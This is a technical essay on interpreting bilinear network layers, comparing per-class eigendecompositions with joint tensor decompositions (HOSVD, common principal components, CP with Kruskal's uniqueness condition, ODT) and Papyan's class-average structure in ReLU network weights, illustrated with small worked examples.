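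B's eigenvectors follow the same pattern, with t in place of p, so its top eigenvector is about (0.87, 0, 0.5). The cosine between the top eigenvectors of A and B is 0.75, and no other pair with nonzero eigenvalues is closer. Someone comparing the two lists of eigenvectors would see a resemblance but could not tell that it comes from the two classes sharing s exactly.

The blending also changes the effect of removing a component. On the input s, A's logit is 1.25, of which 1 comes from s and 0.25 from its overlap with p. Removing A's top eigenvector lowers this logit to 0.125. On the input p, the logit also falls from 1.25 to 0.125, so the removal damages both features equally. Removing ss^T from A's matrix instead would lower the logit to 0.25 on s but only to 1 on p.

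### How far eigenvectors drift from features

The example is a case of a general rule. For two features of length 1 with cosine c, multiplying Q = ss^T + pp^T by their sum and by their difference gives

Q(s + p) = (1 + c)s + (c + 1)p = (1 + c)(s + p)

Q(s − p) = (1 − c)s + (c − 1)p = (1 − c)(s − p)

The eigenvalues are therefore 1 + c and 1 − c, and the eigenvectors point along the sum and difference of the two features. If c is negative, flipping the sign of p makes c positive and leaves pp^T unchanged. The top eigenvector then has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each feature.

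Less overlap makes this match worse. As c approaches zero, the cosine falls towards 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees. When c is exactly zero, the two eigenvalues are equal, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane of s and p are valid eigenvectors, including s and p themselves. With any overlap, the eigenvalues differ, and the only eigenvectors in that plane lie along the sum and the difference of s and p.

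Features of unequal strength do better. If Q = a ss^T + b pp^T, the two eigenvalues are

(a + b ± √((a − b)² + 4abc²))/2

and, when both strengths are positive, the top eigenvector leans towards the stronger feature.

| Cosine between features | Strengths | Eigenvalues | Cosine of top eigenvector with stronger feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.87 (either feature) |
| 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 2.37 and 0.63 | 0.97 |
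| 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.74 (either feature) |
| 0.1 | 1.2 and 1 | 1.25 and 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 2 and 1 | 2.02 and 0.98 | 0.995 |

The eigenvectors are close to the features if the overlap is small and the strengths are far enough apart. But the eigenvalues do not determine the strengths. Eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5 could come from two orthogonal features with those strengths, or from two features of strength 1 at 60 degrees to each other.

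The problem can also occur when the matrices of A and B almost commute. They do so if s, p and t are almost orthogonal, and a basis close to s, p and t then almost diagonalizes both. But A's top eigenvector lies near (s + p)/√2 and B's near (s + t)/√2, and the cosine between them is only about 0.5.

### What one class leaves undecided

It would be unfair to blame orthogonality alone. For any angle θ, the outer products of the two vectors

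cos θ s + sin θ p and cos θ p − sin θ s

with themselves add up to the same matrix, ss^T + pp^T. An angle of zero gives the original features. An angle of 45 degrees gives the eigenvectors, scaled so that their squared lengths are the eigenvalues. A's matrix contains nothing that favours one angle over another, so a method that looked only at A and dropped the orthogonality constraint would have no reason to choose s.

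A's matrix does determine the plane that contains s and p. B's matrix determines the plane that contains s and t. The two planes meet only along s, so decomposing the classes together can recover it. Even then, the claim that the classes "really" share s rests on simplicity, because s, p and t describe both classes with three directions, whereas the two sets of eigenvectors use four.

Some evidence suggests that features overlap like this in practice. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of the language model Qwen 3.5. Each learned feature was a symmetric matrix. In one version, each feature was a mixture of a few rank-one matrices built from a shared list of directions, which did not have to be orthogonal. Plots of these features often showed several non-orthogonal directions within a single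 feature. The mixtures also reconstructed the activations better than features with one direction each.

Dropping orthogonality made the individual parts less stable. Among autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse activity, individual features agreed by 15–50%, while the whole subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that if decompositions reconstruct the activations about equally well, it matters more which one people can interpret than which one is true. That may be reasonable for describing activity, but it is less helpful for removing a particular feature, because what gets removed would depend on the decomposition.

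### The limits that Pearce and colleagues expected

Pearce and colleagues had already warned in their workshop paper that orthogonality could split a feature among several eigenvectors. They suggested that some eigenvectors might be easier to interpret together with others that are often active at the same time, and left the study of such patterns to future work.

In the three-class example, the activations alone don't distinguish the inputs s and p, which both give 1.125 for A's top eigenvector and 0.125 for the second. The overlap with the second eigenvector is positive for s and negative for p, but squaring removes the sign. A study of eigenvectors that are active together would therefore need to record the overlaps before squaring.

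The digit 5 may be a real case of splitting. Pearce and colleagues compare its two top-stroke eigenvectors to Gabor filters, which have alternating positive and negative stripes. Two overlapping strokes at different heights would produce something similar, since their sum is a broad stroke and their difference is a positive stripe next to a negative one. So the stripes may come partly from the orthogonality constraint rather than from what the network learned about 5s. This explanation fits only loosely, because the eigenvectors are orthogonal as inputs to the bilinear layer but not necessarily as images.

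A second limit is that one eigenvector can have several meanings. For the digit 1, a single eigenvector responds to opposite slants. The strongest eigenvector for the word "swim" mixed "love to" with putting on clothes, and Pearce and colleagues say both depend on a broader context of being at a pool or near water. Two overlapping features of similar strength would merge in this way, but nobody has shown that this is the cause here. Pearce and colleagues expected more such mixing in language models, where any one input contains only a few of the many possible words, and thought eigenvectors alone would not be enough to find features with a single meaning.

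The longer paper adds that orthogonality may be a greater problem for high-rank matrices, which have many eigenvalues of substantial size. The table above suggests that this is because even small overlaps are enough to mix features when many of them have similar strengths. The digit networks need only a few eigenvectors per digit, so their readable pictures are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a high-rank matrix.

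Language models probably make this harder. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which Sharkey and colleagues say is possible if each feature is rarely active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such features can be nearly but not exactly orthogonal. Decomposing each class separately partly gets around the limit on the number of features, because each class has its own full set of eigenvectors. But within a class, the eigenvectors can still mix nearly orthogonal features if their strengths are similar. Pearce and colleagues proposed relaxing the orthogonality constraint by applying sparse dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, directly to the layer's tensor.

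### What orthogonality is good for

The workshop paper's first argument for eigenvectors is that the full set reproduces the layer's computation exactly and depends only on the weights. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, depends on its training data and leaves some of the activity unexplained. The eigenvalues also rank the components by size, and each eigenvector interacts only with itself.

The absence of cross terms is not unique to the eigendecomposition, because (s·x)² + (p·x)² has none either. Orthogonality ensures that an input along one eigenvector gets no response from the others in its class. Because s and p are not orthogonal, an input along s also gets a response of 0.25 from p, so the strength of s alone does not give the logit.

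Orthogonality also gives the best approximation with few terms, and this is where it conflicts most with shared features. The squares of all the entries in A's matrix add up to 2.5. A single term built from the top eigenvector accounts for 90% of that total, while the best single term built from s accounts for 62.5%. The blend is therefore a better choice than the true feature for compressing class A to one component, because the true feature leaves out more of p.

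Nema and colleagues argue, in discussing how to remove abilities, that a bilinear layer can lose one orthogonal part without disturbing the rest. Their simpler test used two functions, each the product of a 32-number input's projections onto two directions. They varied the second function's directions from orthogonal to the first function's directions to parallel with them. Networks learned the sum of both functions and then had to unlearn the first.

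When the directions were orthogonal, the bilinear network dropped the first function and kept the second at its target strength of about 60, while networks with ReLU and similar nonlinearities reached only about 30. When the directions were parallel, the two functions were identical, and the bilinear network cut their combined strength from about 120 to 60. The parallel case provides little evidence about separating features, because there was only one direction to learn.

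Features like s and p fall between these extremes, where the theory is less reassuring because it covers a change in the strength of one orthogonal part while the directions of all the parts stay fixed. Removing s from class A leaves pp^T, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is p. Both of A's earlier eigenvectors disappear, so removing s is not the same as removing one orthogonal part.

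### Isolating one eigenvector with the pseudoinverse

Overlap between classes is also a problem for anyone who wants to activate only one eigenvector. In the example, an input along A's top eigenvector adds 1.5 to A's logit through that eigenvector, but it also adds 0.84 to B's logit through B's top eigenvector.

Pearce and colleagues dealt with this by using the pseudoinverse, which extends the idea of a matrix inverse to matrices that are not square. Put the chosen eigenvectors v_1, ..., v_n in the columns of a matrix V, and let m_i be row i of its pseudoinverse. If none of the eigenvectors is a combination of the others, then

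m_i · v_i = 1, and m_i · v_j = 0 for every other j

So m_i is an input that activates v_i and no other eigenvector in the chosen set.

The pattern that activates A's top eigenvector but not B's is about (0.49, 1.14, −0.86). Its cosine with A's eigenvector is 0.66, but its cosine with s is only 0.33. Its cosines with p and t are 0.82 and −0.33. Both eigenvectors respond to the shared feature, so an input can activate only one of them through what the classes do not share. The pattern is therefore a poor guide to what class A normally responds to.

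The pattern is isolated only within the chosen set. It still raises B's logit by 0.49 through B's second eigenvector, which was not in the set. Adding every eigenvector to the set would not solve this. Ten classes have ten times as many eigenvectors as the space has dimensions, so some must be linear combinations of others.

Pearce and colleagues use the same construction on the output side to rewrite the layer in terms of its eigenvectors. If the readout directions are independent, each eigenvector of class k writes along a direction that has a dot product of 1 with u_k and 0 with the others. Removing the eigenvector's term then changes only the logit for class k, so the term is class-specific in the strictest sense, even if the eigenvector contains a stroke that other classes also use. Ten readout directions that sum to zero are not independent, but if that is their only dependence, removing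 the term has an equivalent effect. The logit for class k changes by 0.9 units and each of the others by 0.1 in the opposite direction, so the differences among the other nine stay the same.

### Masks that make digits look like a 3 to the network

Pearce and colleagues used these patterns to build adversarial masks, which are patterns added to an image to make a network misclassify it. Adding ε times m_i to the input x changes the term for eigenvector i from λ_i(v_i · x)² to λ_i(v_i · x + ε)². The terms for the other chosen eigenvectors stay the same. If λ_i is positive, a large enough mask will raise this term, so the open question is whether a fairly weak mask changes the network's answer.

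They took the top 10 positive eigenvectors as the chosen set and made masks for the digit 3. The network had trained on images with added noise, which tends to make such attacks harder. Averaged over masks from the top three eigenvectors, accuracy fell significantly more than it did when the pixels of the same masks were randomly shuffled. The network also misclassified more images as 3s. The illustrated eigenvector looks like a 3, but the mask made from it does not. We would expect this from the small example if the digits share strokes.

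A second experiment used a network trained without noise, whose eigenvectors had large values near the edge of the image. The researchers restricted the mask to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, and it again had a stronger effect than the random baseline. They found this weakness by looking at the eigenvectors, without running an optimization. They connect the masks to earlier findings that adversarial examples can exploit patterns that predict the class but are easy to disturb, which may be why such examples often fool other networks too.

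Pearce and colleagues present the masks as evidence that the eigenvectors are causally important. The results do show that directions computed from the weights can steer the network towards a particular digit. But a shuffled mask is a weak comparison because shuffling destroys all spatial structure. A smooth pattern unrelated to 3s would have been a harder test. The experiment also can't show that an eigenvector corresponds to a single feature. In the three-class example, the mask for A's top eigenvector raises A's logit far more than B's, even though that eigenvector is an equal blend of s and p.

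## Decomposing all the classes together

In the three-class example, it takes the matrices of both A and B to single out the shared feature s. A joint decomposition makes use of this by describing every class with the same list of input directions:

Q_c = Σ_r a_cr b_r b_r^T

The vectors b_r have length 1 and are common to all classes. The number a_cr, called a loading, is the strength with which class c uses direction r. The logit of class c is then the sum of a_cr (b_r · x)² over all the directions. For the example, the loadings are:

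| Class | s | p | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A column with one nonzero entry is a class-specific component, and a column with several is a shared component. On this reading, p is specific to A, t is specific to B, and A and B share s.

The eigenvectors of separate classes also fit the formula, but only trivially. Ten digits with 300 eigenvectors each give a table with 3,000 columns, and every column has a single nonzero entry because each eigenvector comes from one class. A joint decomposition is informative about sharing between classes only if it uses fewer columns.

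### Higher-order singular value decomposition

The easiest way to combine the classes is to write each class's matrix as one long row, stack the rows and take an ordinary SVD. Pearce and colleagues describe this as the simplest form of higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which extends the SVD to tensors. Each term consists of a list of contributions, one per class, and a symmetric matrix with its own eigenvectors. The lists are orthogonal, and so are the matrices when treated as long vectors.

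In the example, one term raises the logits of A and B equally, through a multiple of 2ss^T + pp^T + tt^T. The other raises A's logit and lowers B's, through a multiple of pp^T − tt^T, where the shared feature s cancels. The top eigenvector of the sum has a cosine of 0.95 with s, compared with 0.87 for that of A alone. The two eigenvectors of the difference have cosines of 0.99 with p and t. The method therefore recovers the directions almost correctly, but p and t appear as opposite ends of one contrast, although each is a feature of its own class.

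On the digit network, the leading output direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which all have a strong upright stroke, from digits dominated by a horizontal stroke, mainly 5. The next direction split the digits by the orientation of the top stroke. Weaker directions captured parts of digits that were harder to describe, and a single digit such as 5 or 6 sometimes dominated a direction. Pearce and colleagues found the results not much easier to interpret than the digit-by-digit eigenvectors. They expect the method to become more useful, and to need more computation, as the number of classes grows. That seems right, since examining the eigenvectors of 4,096 tokens one token at a time would be impractical.

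A fuller version of HOSVD also finds one orthogonal set of input directions for all the classes. It needs a weight for every pair of directions in every class, because a single orthogonal set rarely removes the cross terms from all the matrices at once. This is a Tucker decomposition, one of several formats that *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) compares. Stable SVD-based algorithms can compute it, but it is not unique, because rotating the directions and adjusting the weights to match gives the same tensor.

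### Contrasts as units of learning

At least one kind of network learns in orthogonal contrasts, so a contrast such as vertical against horizontal is not necessarily just a by-product of orthogonality. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row with no nonlinearity in between. In their example, the network receives one of four items (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and predicts its properties. The SVD of the correlations between items and properties has one mode that treats all the items alike and three that contrast animals with plants, bird with fish, and flower with tree.

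A small version with seven properties shows where these modes come from. Suppose that all four items grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The uniform mode then has strength √7, or about 2.65, the animal–plant mode has strength √3, or about 1.73, and the other two have strength 1. (Because those two are equally strong, the SVD would accept any other orthogonal pair in the same plane.) No mode belongs to the canary. To single it out, one adds a quarter of the uniform pattern, a quarter of the animal–plant pattern and half of the bird–fish pattern:

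(1, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)/4 + (1, 1, −1, −1)/4 + (1, −1, 0, 0)/2

Saxe and colleagues solved the equations of learning exactly for small initial weights, a low learning rate and nearly uncorrelated inputs. Each mode grows on its own, slowly at first and then quickly. Starting from a small value ε, a mode of strength s needs a time of about

(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.01, the uniform mode in the small version takes about 2.1τ, the animal–plant mode 3.0τ and the two finer modes 4.6τ. The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants before it can tell a canary from a salmon. A network with a single matrix shows no such stages, because all its modes approach their final strengths at the same rate. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network had gone through a similar sequence, from broad distinctions to fine ones.

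These networks learn in orthogonal modes, so a component for each item would misdescribe the process. This gives HOSVD some support, though not much for digits, because the theory covers linear networks. Even in those networks, the finished matrix can be split in other ways that give identical outputs, so the case for the contrasts rests on the history of training. It is an open question whether the digit network learned the contrast between vertical and horizontal as a unit.

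### One orthonormal basis for every class

Statisticians met a version of the joint problem when comparing groups, such as related species measured on the same traits. Each group has a covariance matrix, which records how the traits vary together. Flury (1986), in *Asymptotic Theory for Common Principal Component Analysis*, worked with a model in which one orthogonal matrix β makes all of them diagonal:

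β^T Σ_i β = Λ_i for every group i

The groups have the same eigenvectors but may have different eigenvalues. Applied to classes, this is the loading table with the b_r also required to be orthonormal. It can hold exactly only if all the interaction matrices commute.

The statistical fitting procedure cannot be applied directly, because it assumes positive-definite matrices, whose eigenvalues are all above zero, and interaction matrices usually have negative eigenvalues too. A least-squares version avoids this problem by choosing the orthonormal basis that minimizes the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries across the matrices.

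For A and B, such a basis can account for about 88% of the squared entries. One of its vectors has a cosine of 0.98 with s. The other two have cosines of only 0.79 with p and t, because they must be orthogonal to the first vector, which is close to s. The loadings of A are about 1.33, 0.64 and nearly zero, and those of B are the same with the last two exchanged. Someone reading this table would correctly conclude that A and B share one direction and that each has one of its own, but would get two of the three directions substantially wrong.

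The size of a layer is also an obstacle. According to *Unconstrained representation of orthogonal matrices with application to common principle components* (2019), the statistical model has no closed-form solution, and the standard algorithm improves the basis by rotating two vectors at a time. A basis for a 300-dimensional layer has 44,850 such pairs. *Estimating Common Principal Components in High Dimensions* (2013) calls the standard method ineffective for large problems and proposes a faster search, but any search can return at most 300 orthogonal components for a layer of this size.

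### Letting the directions overlap

Canonical polyadic decomposition (CP) writes a tensor as a sum of as few rank-one terms as possible, without requiring them to be orthogonal. For a third-order tensor, each term is the outer product of three vectors. In the r-th term of the class tensor's decomposition, two of these vectors are the same input direction b_r, and the third is column r of the loading table. Borsoi and colleagues note that this is equivalent to factorising all the tensor's slices jointly with shared factors, and that the number of terms can exceed the tensor's dimensions.

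A single matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, but a third-order tensor often has just one. The best-known condition for this comes from a 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal, for which Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, gives a short proof. Define the Kruskal rank of a list of vectors as the largest number k such that every choice of k vectors from the list is linearly independent. A decomposition into R terms is unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within them, if

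k_1 + k_2 + k_3 ≥ 2R + 2

where k_1, k_2 and k_3 are the Kruskal ranks of the three lists of vectors.

The example has R = 3. The directions s, p and t are independent, so k_1 = k_2 = 3. The columns of the loading table are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Any two of them are independent, but the column for s is the sum of the other two, so k_3 = 2. The condition holds with equality, since 3 + 3 + 2 = 2 · 3 + 2. With class A alone, there are two directions and the table has one row, so the sum is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, less than the required 2 · 2 + 2 = 6. Adding the second class removes the freedom to rotate s into p.

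Rhodes starts the proof from an older idea that also gives a way to compute the answer. Let S = Q_A + Q_B = 2ss^T + pp^T + tt^T, which has an inverse, and multiply Q_A by that inverse. The matrix Q_A S^−1 has the rows (0.5, 0.29, −0.29), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). It is not symmetric, so its eigenvectors do not have to be orthogonal, and they turn out to be exactly s, p and t:

Q_A S^−1 s = s/2, Q_A S^−1 p = p, Q_A S^−1 t = 0

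Each eigenvalue is A's share of the total loading on that direction. A has half of s, all of p and none of t.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) can prove uniqueness in some cases that the condition doesn't cover. For ten digits and a 300-dimensional input, Kruskal's condition covers at most 304 components, since 300 + 300 + 10 = 2 · 304 + 2. That may be enough for the digit networks, in which about 100 eigenvectors account for nearly all of the accuracy.

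### Features that only one class uses

If the input directions are independent, Kruskal's condition holds when no two columns of the loading table are proportional. This is a problem for finding class-specific components, because two features specific to the same class have proportional columns. Suppose that A has a second feature of its own, q, with a loading of 0.5. Its column is (0.5, 0, 0), which is proportional to the column for p, so the Kruskal rank of the table drops to 1 and the condition fails.

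The decomposition becomes ambiguous here. The sum pp^T + 0.5qq^T contributes only to A, so other pairs of directions in the plane of p and q can replace p and q without changing any class's matrix. The same lemma in Rhodes shows that, as long as the directions are independent, the tensor still determines the space spanned by each group of features with proportional columns. A joint decomposition can therefore find s and the plane that belongs to A, but it gives no more reason to choose particular directions within that plane than an eigendecomposition does.

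So the method is better at isolating shared features, provided that they serve different combinations of classes, than at separating the features of one class. Trained networks probably seldom have exactly proportional columns, because a stroke typical of a 3 is likely to lower the other digits' scores by different amounts. If the columns were nearly proportional, the answer would be unique in principle but sensitive to small errors.

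### Where the fitting goes wrong

Trained weights rarely equal a short sum exactly, so people search for a good approximation. Borsoi and colleagues report that computing a CP decomposition is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Eigenvalue methods like the one above work under certain conditions. Otherwise people use local searches, such as adjusting one set of vectors while holding the others fixed. These often do well, but they can stop at a solution that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Running the search from several starting points helps to reveal this.

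The method also leaves open the number of components. With an SVD, going from ten terms to eleven leaves the first ten unchanged, but in CP, adding a term can change all the others. One cannot build a CP decomposition by finding the best single term, subtracting it and repeating, because the subtraction can increase the tensor's rank (*Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank*, 2009). A table fitted with 50 columns may therefore have little in common with one fitted with 60, and a statement such as "3 and 5 share this component" may hold for only one of them.

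The strangest failure is that a best approximation may not exist. Suppose that the input is (x_1, x_2), that one class has the logit 2x_1x_2, and that another has the logit x_1². An exact table for these two classes needs three columns. With two columns, one can use the directions (1, 1/n) and (1, 0), left unscaled here, and give them loadings of n and −n for the first class and 1 and 0 for the second. The first class's logit becomes

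n(x_1 + x_2/n)² − n x_1² = 2x_1x_2 + x_2²/n

The error shrinks for both classes as n grows. No value of n is best, so a search will keep increasing it. At n = 100, the loadings are 100 and −100, and the two directions are almost parallel. *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* traces the first observations of this behaviour to numerical work in psychology and chemistry. Stegeman and De Lathauwer (2011), in *Are diverging CP components always nearly proportional?*, proved that components which diverge in groups of two or three almost always become parallel in this way.

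Such a table would be badly misleading. Its two columns look like extremely important components that oppose each other, and removing either one would severely distort the logit, even though their combined effect is modest. Capping the size of the loadings prevents the divergence but makes the result depend on the cap. For tensors that satisfy Kruskal's condition, according to *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026), an arbitrarily close approximation needs as many terms as an exact decomposition, so a shorter sum cannot get arbitrarily close to the tensor as it does here.

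### Which loadings count as zero

Even a perfect fit does not settle which components are class-specific. Softmax ignores any amount added to every logit, so subtracting a column's average from all its entries leaves the predictions unchanged. Doing this for the example gives:

| Class | s | p | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | −2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Now p counts against B and C as well as for A, and no column has exactly one nonzero entry. The directions and probabilities are unchanged.

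Training can impose the second convention. Weight decay favours readout directions that sum to zero, which makes the classes' interaction matrices sum to zero as well. If the matrices b_r b_r^T are linearly independent, every column of loadings must then sum to zero, so no column can have exactly one nonzero entry, however specialised its component is.

One could avoid the problem with a test based on differences, calling a component specific to a class if all the other classes have equal loadings on it. By this test, p is specific to A in both tables. But s is now specific to C, because A and B have equal loadings on it. Subtracting 1 from the original column for s gives (0, 0, −1), a component that only lowers the logit of C. Saying that A and B share this feature therefore describes the same predictions as saying that the feature is evidence against C.

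The ambiguity is total when there are only two classes. Every column becomes a multiple of (1, −1) after centring, so all the columns are proportional and the joint decomposition can use only the one matrix that contrasts the two classes. The ambiguity is smaller with more classes. For example, if the digits 3, 5 and 8 share a curve equally and the other seven digits do not use it, no shift can reduce the curve's column to a single nonzero entry.

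### Several layers at once

In a three-layer bilinear network, each logit can contain products of up to eight inputs, and the tensor that describes them is far too large to write down. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that such a tensor splits into small ones arranged in a tree, with the same small tensor repeated throughout each layer. Dooms and colleagues used an algorithm that works with these small tensors, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), on their house-number network. They call such networks χ-nets.

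The algorithm orthogonalises the network from input to output. It first factors the embedding matrix into a product RQ, where the rows of Q are orthonormal, then keeps Q as the new embedding and multiplies R into the next layer. R enters twice because a bilinear layer multiplies two copies of its input. The algorithm then flattens that layer into a matrix and factors it in the same way. At the end, everything that is not orthonormal is in the readout matrix U, and the network computes exactly what it did before.

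Diagonalisation starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. The matrix G = U^T U is the sum of u_c u_c^T over all classes, so it measures how strongly the classes together use each direction of the last hidden layer. Ordering its eigenvectors by eigenvalue ranks these directions by importance. Passing G down through a layer and summing over the layer's other input gives the corresponding matrix for the layer below. Because of the first step, this calculation does not depend on the rest of the tree.

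Truncation keeps the strongest eigenvectors at each level. For a network with L layers, the tree has 2^(L+1) − 1 places where the algorithm drops directions, or 15 for three layers. If truncation removes at most a fraction ε²/15 of the squared size of G at each level, the relative error of the whole tensor is at most ε.

The network had 256 dimensions between layers, and Dooms and colleagues estimated how many of them mattered at four points, from input to output. An SVD of each layer by itself gave about 83, 166, 101 and 229, while ODT gave 2.1, 3.3, 13.3 and 5.7. Most of the apparent complexity of the individual layers therefore never reaches the logits. Removing about 90% of the dimensions reduced accuracy only slightly. Around that point, the loss improved again after worsening. They tentatively suggest that removing only some of the network's accidental correlations harms its performance,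 while removing all of them helps.

ODT is joint in that all the classes contribute to G, but its ranking does not distinguish a direction that many classes use a little from one that a single class uses a lot. It yields a small space shared by all the classes, in which one can then look for each class's eigenvectors. Dooms and colleagues did this for an image of a 3 that resembled a 9. The strongest feature supported 9, but many weak negative features lowered the score of 9 just enough for 3 to win, so using only the top few components would have given the wrong digit.

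The error bound applies to the tensor, and a small error in the tensor does not guarantee a small error in the loss. The calculation also does not account for which inputs occur, though Dooms and colleagues planned to bring the data in later. A tensor format does not produce class-specific features by itself. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025), which argues for building networks from chains of small tensors, found their internal features no more class-selective than those of an ordinary layer.

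### Tables with few entries

None of these methods asks for a loading table with many zeros, although such a table would be the easiest to read. The closest existing work applies the idea to activations. In the bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues from 2026, feature i has the matrix

W_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j w_j^T

This is the loading table again, with learned features in place of classes. Only 0.1% of the entries of C could be nonzero, but training could distribute them unevenly, so one feature might use a single direction and another might use several.

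Removing the limit on C improved the reconstruction of the activations. But the unrestricted features spread over nearly all the available dimensions, whereas five dimensions captured most of the sparse features well. Simple groups of directions appeared only when training required them, which suggests that a joint decomposition of classes would also need an explicit preference for sparse loadings.

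An earlier version, in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), found groups of features after training. It passed the features through a smaller layer with weights D and used the matrix D^T D to identify which features were linked. Dooms and Gauderis combined the ten most strongly linked features in a cluster and plotted inputs along the three leading eigenvectors of the result. Of about 50 clusters they inspected, roughly half showed structure beyond straight lines, such as a circle for the first digits of years. They displayed the most interesting plots, so the examples are weak evidence about the typical cluster.

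Pearce and colleagues proposed sparse dictionary learning for the layer's tensor, but no one seems to have applied it to the class interaction matrices themselves yet. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (August 2026) ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods and counts only three substantive works on it.

For images, by contrast, dictionaries with separate class-specific and shared parts have existed for years. *Learning a low-rank shared dictionary for object classification* (2016) describes two ways that learning class dictionaries can fail. If a method learns only class dictionaries, the shared features end up inside each of them as near-copies. If it adds a shared dictionary without restricting it, that dictionary can absorb the class-specific features too, and in the worst case it can represent every class by itself. To prevent this, the paper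 keeps the shared part low in rank and makes images of different classes use it in similar ways. A version for weights would need a similar restriction, and it would first have to choose a convention for the loadings, because shifting a column changes how many of its entries are zero.

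## Class averages as a part of the weights in ordinary networks

Joint decompositions need a fixed interaction matrix for each class, which a layer with ReLU does not have. But the layer's weights can still be split by class if it was trained with weight decay. Papyan (2020) showed in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* that such weights are an average over the training images. Splitting that average by class gives one rank-one matrix per class and a remainder.

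### How weight decay ties the weights to the images

Take a layer that multiplies the features h from the layer below by its weight matrix W, before any ReLU. For each training image, backpropagation (the standard way to compute how each weight affects the loss) produces a vector δ, the backpropagated error. Each entry of δ is the rate at which the loss rises as the matching entry of Wh rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then the rank-one matrix δh^T for that image, and weight decay of strength η adds ηW. When training has settled, the total gradient is zero:

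Ave(δh^T) + ηW = 0, so W = −(1/η) Ave(δh^T)

where Ave is the average over all training images. Each image contributes one rank-one matrix, which reads the image's features and writes the opposite of its error.

In the last layer of a softmax network, δ is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the network gives an image of a 3 a probability of 0.97 for 3, 0.02 for 8 and 0.01 for 5, the errors are −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The image's term in W therefore raises the logit of 3 and lowers those of 8 and 5 on inputs with similar features. These errors are small, but dividing them by η, which Papyan set to 0.0005, makes them 2,000 times larger. The errors on each image sum to zero, which is why weight decay leads to readout directions that sum to zero.

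To split W by class, let h_c and δ_c be the average features and the average error for class c. Within a class, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance:

Ave_c(δh^T) = δ_c h_c^T + Ave_c((δ − δ_c)(h − h_c)^T)

Here Ave_c is the average over the images of class c. If every class has the same number of images, averaging the first term over the classes and multiplying by −1/η gives the between-class matrix W_class. The second term gives the within-class part in the same way, and the two parts add up to W.

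Suppose a class has two images with features (3, 1) and (1, 1), and their errors at one output are −0.3 and −0.1. The average of the products is (−0.5, −0.2), while the product of the averages is −0.2 times (2, 1), or (−0.4, −0.2). The remainder, (−0.1, 0), arises because the image with more of the first feature also has the larger error. The within-class part therefore reflects differences among images of the same class, such as 1s with different slants. It is zero if all the images in a class have the same features or all have the same error.

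The formula is exact only where the gradient is zero, and Papyan's derivation leaves out batch normalization, a rescaling of each unit's activity that the trained networks used. Computing W_class also requires the training images and their labels, whereas the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer can be computed from the weights alone.

### Projecting out the class averages

Papyan tested whether W_class accounts for the largest singular values of real weight matrices. The networks had eight layers, with 2,048 ReLU units in each hidden layer. The datasets included MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

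The test is a projection, which Papyan calls a knockout. If the columns of U are the directions that W_class writes and the columns of V are the directions that it reads, the knockout replaces W by

(I − UU^T) W (I − VV^T)

where I is the identity matrix. The result neither reads nor writes any of those directions.

In the deeper layers, the ten largest singular values were much larger than the others. The knockout largely eliminated this group and left the rest of the top 150 almost unchanged. In the early layers, the ten largest were not much larger than the others even before the knockout.

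The number of these singular values matches the number of classes because W_class is a sum of ten rank-one matrices and so has at most ten nonzero singular values. Papyan attributes the largest of the ten to the averages over all the images, which leaves nine for the differences between classes, so each singular value does not correspond to a single class.

Ten random directions in a space of 2,048 would hardly overlap with the strongest directions of W, so the result is good evidence that those directions come from the class averages. The result concerns singular values, though, and Papyan did not use it to measure how well the network classifies without those directions. The projection also removes more than W_class, since it deletes anything in the within-class part that lies along the same directions.

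Papyan warns against relying on the singular values. If the class averages are small, or if there are more classes than dimensions, no group of singular values will stand apart from the rest, but one can still measure the averages.

### Pairs of classes in the gradients

The gradients can be split more finely by computing one for each image under every possible label, such as the gradient an image of a 3 would produce if its label were 8. Averaging these over the images of each digit gives 100 cross-class averages, one for each pair of actual and assumed digit. Papyan weighted each gradient by the probability that the network assigns to the assumed label, so pairs that the network tends to confuse count for more.

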